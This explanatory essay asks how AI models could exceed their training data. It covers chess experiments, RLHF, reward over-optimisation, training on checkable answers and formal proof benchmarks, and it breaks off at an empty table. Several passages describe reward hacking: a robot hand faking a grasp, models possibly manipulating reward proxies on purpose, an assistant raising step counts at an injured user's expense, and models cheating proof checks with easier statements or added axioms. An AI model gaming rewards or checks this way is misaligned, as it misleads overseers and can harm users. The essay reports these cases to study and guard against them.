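Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most probable answer does. If one player knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, the right move is still the most probable one in the data, so a model trained only on that player's games can outplay them.

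The essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes the same case with an older example. At a fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198, because the individual errors mostly cancelled out. Readers replied that only random errors cancel, and that much human error could be shared bias, as in the right-hand column of the table. They also questioned whether an unusual choice of words is always an error. One mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible, and a vote on the next word would remove some of what makes that kind of writing good.

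### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on data from Lichess, a free chess website whose users played about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained several models with 50 million parameters each. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result. The models received no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

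At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, although elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. At temperature 1, these two models did not clearly exceed their caps, as the proof predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The gain came mostly from a small share of positions. Over 100 games, the researchers compared the moves that the lowest-rated model made at near-zero temperature with those it would have made at temperature 1. The near-zero-temperature moves raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. The model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move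 only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were not diverse enough. They found that in common positions, players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps. They describe a 1000-rated player as like a noisy 1500-rated player, but say the same relation does not hold between 1500- and 2000-rated players. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because the three datasets also differ in skill. A small simulation supports it more directly. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. The trained model beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough and the temperature was low.

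Majority voting also describes the chess result only loosely. After about the sixteenth move, most positions occur just once in the data, so there is only one recorded move for each and no vote to take. The model has to treat similar positions as if they were the same. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

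### Three ways to outperform the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors skill denoising and add two other routes. In skill selection, different people know different subjects, and the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In skill generalisation, the model combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

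Skill selection can succeed even at temperature 1, because it drops the assumption that everyone answers the same questions equally often. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 90% of the text on their own subject, an exact imitator scores

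$$0.9\times 90\%+0.1\times 30\%=84\%.$$

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues derived a condition that must hold for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the average reward of $a$ on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the text on $x$ that $a$ wrote. In words, people must tend to write more where they are better than others. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text on both, it would hold, but the model would still do worse than she does.

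To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. Each simulated expert had its own copy of the network, with some facts right and others wrong, and wrote short paragraphs from it. They trained language models on these paragraphs, then had the models complete sentences such as "The capital of this country is".

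In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made plausible errors, such as naming the wrong country, on the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most probable token. About 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact, while the others' errors are spread over many alternatives, so the correct answer is usually the most common one. When the model sampled at temperature 1 instead, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%.

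For selection, the facts were divided into 5,000 subject areas. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better when the experts kept more strictly to subjects they knew.

Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born. Neither can say where the film's director was born, but combining their facts gives the answer. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step answers in which one expert knew both steps. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the new two-step questions that needed facts from different experts, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Varied wording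 raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy exceeded 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, since at least one expert knows each fact.

Even so, no expert in the experiment could have given a correct two-step answer. In the earlier example of 100 proofs, a model might reach the unwritten 10 in this way if the better proof combined ideas that different mathematicians had already published, but not if it depended on an idea that none of them had published. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not cover skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability absent from the data.

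Another experiment, in chess, shows how incomplete generalisation can be. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports on a model that was never trained to predict moves made while the king was in check, although such moves still appeared in the games it read. When the king was in check, the model gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check but were otherwise legal, compared with 2% for an ordinarily trained model. But where a player had at least two legal ways out of check, the legal move it rated most likely was the one played in 64% of cases, close to the ordinary model's 68%. The model had learned most of the skill of choosing between legal replies from the rest of the games, but not the rule that a player must get out of check.

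### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave a different reason to expect models to exceed human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that predicting a text can require more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8633 = 89 × 97". The author can easily write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right has to predict 89 after seeing only 8633, so it has to factor the number. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are very large. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper record what they observed in an experiment, but a model has to predict it.

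This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. In the proof, an "expert" is a distribution over what comes next in a text. On the page of primes, the correct factors always come next, so its author scores 100% by that measure, even if the author could not have factored any of the numbers. A perfect imitator would also score 100%, and would be better at factoring than any mathematician. The quality of the text limits an exact imitator, and people can write text they could not have predicted.

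The argument is about what would lower the loss, which a real network may never learn to do. Yudkowsky took it as obvious that GPT models would not factor large numbers. Some readers disputed his claim that the task of these models is harder than being a human. One reviewer noted that more intelligent people are also better at the things humans do, so being human has no fixed level of difficulty to compare with. Yudkowsky then endorsed a more modest reading, in which the training objective keeps favouring improvement after a model reaches human level.

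What any model could predict is also limited. In a comment on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it for papers from 2020. A reader objected that nothing written before 2010 would describe a species of bacteria discovered later. Others answered that a model could still lower its loss by working out the parts that follow from earlier evidence. Both points fit the mathematics, since better prediction can reduce all of the loss except the entropy of the text.

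### Ability inside the model and quality of the output

A model can predict people well without producing good output itself. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make and acts them out on stage, though she can be far less prone to error than he is. Similarly, a chess model trained on beginners' games lowers its loss by predicting their blunders, and when sampled at temperature 1 it will blunder as often as they do.

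Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether a model that plays badly is capable of better chess than it shows. They studied Maia-2, which predicts human players' moves. Its input includes the rating of the player to imitate, in 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates a weak player but finds the best move when it imitates a strong one.

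They first looked for chess knowledge in the numbers the network computes while choosing a move. For each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to the queen, they trained a simple classifier to tell from those numbers whether the concept was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating, so the information was still there when the model played like a beginner.

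To test whether the model could act on this information, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns the internal numbers into a choice of move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the last layer using only the internal numbers from the highest rating band. In another test, they left the parameters unchanged and strengthened the internal signals linked to the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random signals.

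These results show that a model's output can be much worse than what it is capable of, but they don't show that Maia-2 is better than the people it learned from. The researchers chose positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move when imitating strong players. Each retrained layer also worked well mainly on its own concept, so none made Maia-2 a stronger player overall. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

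### Asking for better work than the data contain

If a model can imitate players of different strengths, perhaps a user could ask it to imitate someone better than anyone in the data. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined this idea for language models that work as pure predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Such a model treats the prompt as evidence about the text and continues with whatever was most likely to follow. Asking for excellent work can therefore help, because it makes a skilled author more likely. It stops helping when no plausible author could have written the work, because the model then predicts something else, even if it has the ability to produce the work. For example, a page headed as the definitive textbook on an unsolved problem is more likely to be an April Fools' Day joke than a genuine breakthrough.

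The most likely author of excellent work also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990 that would have meant a game between top grandmasters, but by 2022 it almost certainly meant a game played by a computer. A request for work beyond human ability may therefore lead the model to imitate an AI system. This worried them because the imagined system might have harmful aims. They suggest making requests increasingly ambitious and stopping when the results no longer improve.

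Their argument is theoretical, but researchers have run closely related experiments on models that choose actions. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a model trained on records of games and simulated robots. The records included the return at each step, meaning the total reward collected from then on. After training, the user requests a return and the model chooses actions that tend to go with it. In the tasks tested, requesting higher returns generally led to higher scores. In a few Atari games, such as Seaquest, the user could request a return above the best in the data, which the paper describes as the model being "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

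Later work found that this is unreliable. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simpler model of the same kind and tried requests ranging from 80% of the best return in the data to twice an expert's return. No single request worked best on every dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the reason: the training objective does not determine what a model does when the request is far above anything in the data. If developers labelled the 100 proofs with their marks, a request for a 9 would return the best one, but the loss would not determine how the model responds to a request for a 10.

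*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) shows how this can fail even when all the pieces of a perfect performance are in the data. A player chooses twice between option A, which earns nothing, and option B, which earns one point. The data contain a game of A then B and a game of B then A, both worth one point, but no game of B then B. A model asked for two points therefore has no example to follow. If it falls back on what it learned from the one-point games, which start with A as often as with B, it may start with A.

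Chance creates another problem. Suppose a safe investment always pays 60, while a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every example with a return of 100 comes from the gamble, so a model asked for 100 will gamble and earn 10 on average. The survey describes the same effect in random environments, where asking for a high return can select actions with a small chance of a very good outcome over actions with a good average outcome.

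A more cautious method is to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out exactly what this does. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of an action, $q(a)$ its chance of success and $\bar q$ the average chance of success, the new probability is

$$\pi_+(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{\bar q}.$$

Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely. Russo proved that performing this step exactly never lowers the success rate. The step can also correct a shared mistake, whereas a low temperature makes that mistake more frequent. In the example where three players make the same mistake 60% of the time, keeping only the right moves gives a model that is always right. The improvement comes from the labels that mark moves as right or wrong, which the human moves alone do not provide.

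The gain can also be tiny. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and both appear equally often in the original data. Imitating only the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always choosing the second action would give 50.5%. As in the automatic selection loop described earlier, an action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero.

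A robot experiment shows how much added information can improve imitation. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks at which people controlling a robot succeeded in at most 10% of attempts, such as moving a plate of loose tomatoes without spilling them. The researchers then added software that blocks or adjusts risky movements, such as tilting the plate too far, and revised it after each round of failures. With this help, the operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Models trained on the assisted attempts succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with the same software running. The models did much better than people working alone, but no better than the assisted people they imitated.

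## What changes when a model is trained on rewards instead of examples?

An imitation loss counts the 10-mark proof that nobody wrote as an error. A reward scores the output itself, so if a model occasionally produces that proof and the reward reflects its quality, training can make the proof more common even though it is not in the data.

Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. In each round, the model produces several outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers normally start from a pretrained model, because a model that produced random text would almost never earn a reward. How much the training can improve the model depends on where the reward comes from.

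### Rewards from human comparisons

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many readers can tell which of two proofs is clearer without being able to write either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. Developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

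Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that a person prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher. The training program adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, using the same cross-entropy loss as next-token prediction. The reward model therefore also imitates people, but it imitates their judgements instead of their writing.

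This lets training go beyond demonstrations, up to the limit of what the judges can tell apart. Suppose the judges compare the 10, which no one had written before, with the 9, the best published proof, and prefer the 10 three times out of four. The fitted reward of the 10 is then higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, and training favours it. If the judges cannot follow the new proof and choose at random, the rewards are equal and training does not favour either proof. If a false proof is convincing enough to win three comparisons out of four, training favours the false proof. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so.

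### Rewards from automatic checks

In some subjects, the reward can come from an automatic verifier, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a program that compares the model's answer to a mathematical problem with the known answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such verifiable rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

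The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has most to learn.

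Training on rewards can improve a model only as far as the check can detect improvement. A pass-or-fail proof checker gives the same reward to a valid proof worth 5 marks as to one worth 10, so training does not favour the better one. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess after faulty reasoning, and somebody must already know the right answer. A formal proof checker needs no known answer, so it can reward a proof of something that nobody has proved before, though that alone does not show that the result beats all human work. Many tasks have no exact check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing and open-ended questions as examples, for which developers return to reward models or use a language model as judge.

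### Self-play and learning from experience

In self-play, a program plays a game against copies of itself, and the rules decide the reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training makes the winner's moves more likely. Since the opponent improves along with the program, the games stay difficult. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, learned Go this way without studying any human games.

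When a model learns a game by playing against versions of itself, human examples and opinions don't limit how well it can play. It can improve until it plays perfectly under the rules, provided that training keeps finding improvements. Training may not, because beating the current opponent is not always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, but loses to one who always chooses scissors, who in turn loses to rock. In the same way, each new version of a model can beat the last without any overall improvement. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping older versions among the opponents.

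Outside games, one copy of a model can write problems for another to solve, but something still has to check the solutions. Yang and colleagues add that the problems must remain varied, solvable and relevant. A model that sets itself familiar problems can keep earning rewards without learning anything new.

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader case for this kind of training in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that if people judge an agent's plans before seeing the results, the agent cannot discover a strategy that those people undervalue. In their view, agents should instead act in the world over long periods and learn from measured consequences. For example, a fitness assistant might earn rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

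Such measurements could reward a good plan that every expert would have rejected. But they are still proxies, and an assistant could raise the step count by telling someone with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton proposed that users' feedback should adjust which measurements count, which brings back human judgement, now applied to results.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, training then looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

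$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small one lets the reward dominate. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

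$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Put this expression for the reward into the objective. The terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal model multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

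Suppose that a model can give three answers to a prompt. An ordinary answer has a probability of 0.9899 and a reward of 0, and an excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. A flawed answer has a probability of only 0.0001, but the reward model overrates it and gives it 1.2. If the true quality of the flawed answer is 0, like that of the ordinary one, the optimum looks like this:

| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Flawed | Average reward | Average true quality |
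|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 39.4% | 59.0% | 1.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 92.7% | 6.9% | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.20 | 0.005 |

With a moderate penalty, training on the reward makes the excellent answer, initially one in a hundred, the usual one. This is a large improvement that exact imitation could not have produced. As the penalty weakens further, the flawed answer's slightly higher reward outweighs its initial rarity, and it becomes more common than the excellent answer once $\beta$ falls below about 0.043.

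An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as in the retraining loop of Avestimehr and colleagues. Actual training is even more limited, because the model learns only from the outputs it samples, and an answer that occurs once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly never be sampled.

### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

In the last two rows of the table, the average reward rises while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation of a proxy. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

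A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary outputs would probably not foresee the problem. Among answers drawn from the reference model in the example, the correlation between reward and true quality is 0.99, because the overrated answer rarely occurs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the output with the highest reward and the lowest quality starts with a probability of 2%.

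The same thing can happen without retraining. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 100 attempts in the example, the chosen answer is excellent 63% of the time and flawed 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the figures are 90% and 10%. With 10,000, the flawed answer is likely to appear at least once, so the chosen answer is excellent only 37% of the time.

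Gao and colleagues measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised language models against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves were close to

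$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies trained on more comparisons allowed more improvement before the gold reward fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance, though this finding might depend on the training settings.

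Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then raises quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Length may also have been correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer adds nothing. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might then no longer hold.

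Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fits the results of this approach, with GPT-4 judging quality. Developers who use a reward model can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain it as the language model changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

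Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suit a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model, the average gain in true reward is at most

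$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. At best, the model picks the highest-scoring of these, and the highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve grows only about as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The result also suggests optimising only until $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, because moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

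Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. Under either logarithmic formula, the reward improves slowly as comparisons are added. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

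The 2022 and 2026 experiments both used a large reward model in place of people, so their results leave out the mistakes that human judges make. If people consistently prefer a convincing false proof, a reward model that perfectly predicts their choices will reward it too.

### Does training on checkable answers add abilities?

Training on checkable answers usually raises the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more frequent. They mostly test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is

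$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time on a problem therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time but never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%, while its pass@256 has dropped from nearly 100% to 50%.

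Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A small KL penalty, which might have preserved variety, left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

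A model given many attempts can also guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. In a test on only two problems, it also gave high probability to solutions written by a model trained on rewards. The researchers concluded that current reward training makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@$k$ than the original at every $k$ tested.

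Two studies from 2026 add evidence for this view. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training on checkable answers lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models with seven or eight billion parameters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but answered correctly after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

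Du and colleagues also found that part of the measured improvement came from how answers were presented. The program that graded one model required answers in a particular format. After brief training, the share of answers that were both correct and in that format rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. They then strengthened internal signals linked to formatting and the layout of steps in the original model, without changing its parameters. This raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2%, slightly more than training had.

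Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to show that training can also produce new abilities. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They created new puzzles and a programming language for the game, so that no model could have seen the solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts.

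Training with a pass-or-fail reward alone failed because every attempt earned zero. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Progress soon stalled, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test, but those few gave the model complete successes to learn from when the researchers switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% on puzzles held back for testing. In other tests, models trained by reinforcement learning did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but remained poor at problems that required a different kind of solution.

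A calculation shows how partial credit can make such a difference. Suppose a solution needs 30 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a complete solution is $10^{-30}$, so a model trained only on a pass-or-fail reward would almost certainly never produce one to be rewarded. If credit for individual steps raises their success rate to 90%, the chance of a complete solution is about 4%, which is enough for training to continue with a pass-or-fail reward.

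The 2026 studies also contain some evidence of new abilities. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 40.8%. They regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. Cai and colleagues used a different training schedule and raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then returned to training on rewards. Since these solutions were examples to imitate, the gain does not show that rewards alone would have been enough.

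The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether a model already has an ability depends on how many attempts it gets. Both sides also accept that a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt fails. Ordinary pass-or-fail training therefore mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it can already find, but partial credit can lead it to solutions it would almost never have found before. These experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and much longer training of larger models could give a different result.

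## How can an output be shown to beat all human work when it can be checked?

The automatic checks that supply rewards during training can also provide evidence about a finished output. Anyone can run a proof checker, count the steps in an algorithm or play against a Go program without knowing how a model produced the output. A proof checker shows that a stated theorem follows from the axioms. A count can show that an algorithm needs fewer steps than the best on record, and a contest can show that one player beats certain others. Each check can support a claim to have beaten all human work, but only on the property it tests.

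### Why checking is often easier than producing

In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős, then 18, began to study sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which are all below 8. Checking a set of four means adding up each of its 16 possible groups, including the empty one, and comparing the totals. A set of 20 numbers has about a million groups, which a laptop can check in seconds. But there are more than $10^{95}$ ways to choose 20 numbers below 500,000, so nobody could find the best set by trying them all.

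Most computer scientists believe that, for many problems, a program can check a solution much faster than any method can find one, but nobody has proved this. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a strong form of this belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company published the output so that experts could begin to work out what it means.

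Checking an example can show that a result is achievable, but not that it is the best possible. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 proves that four numbers can have a maximum of 7. Proving that a maximum of 6 is impossible requires ruling out all 15 ways of choosing four numbers from 1 to 6, and for 20 numbers that kind of search is infeasible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an example.

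A general proof is also easy to check once someone has written it in a formal language, but translating it can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model's solution to another of Erdős's problems, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The formal version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the original only cited. Without a formal version, experts must spend time checking the proof. In one recent trial of AI-written proofs, the organisers recruited 30 referees for 39 submissions and had two or three read each one.

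### Formal proof: 68 open problems

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The research institute Epoch AI used Lean to build FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still listed there as open. He included only conjectures whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

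The set addresses a weakness in companies' earlier claims of success, which did not disclose how many problems their models had attempted, how much the companies had spent or how much people had helped. Epoch AI chose the problems in advance and gave every model one attempt at each, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. They were allowed to either prove or disprove each conjecture.

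A model might cheat by proving an easier statement that looks similar, by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by assuming the result as an axiom. To guard against this, a program called Comparator compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a separate environment.

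Of the five models in the first evaluation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures and the other four settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which do not count towards its score. Over all its attempts it settled five:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
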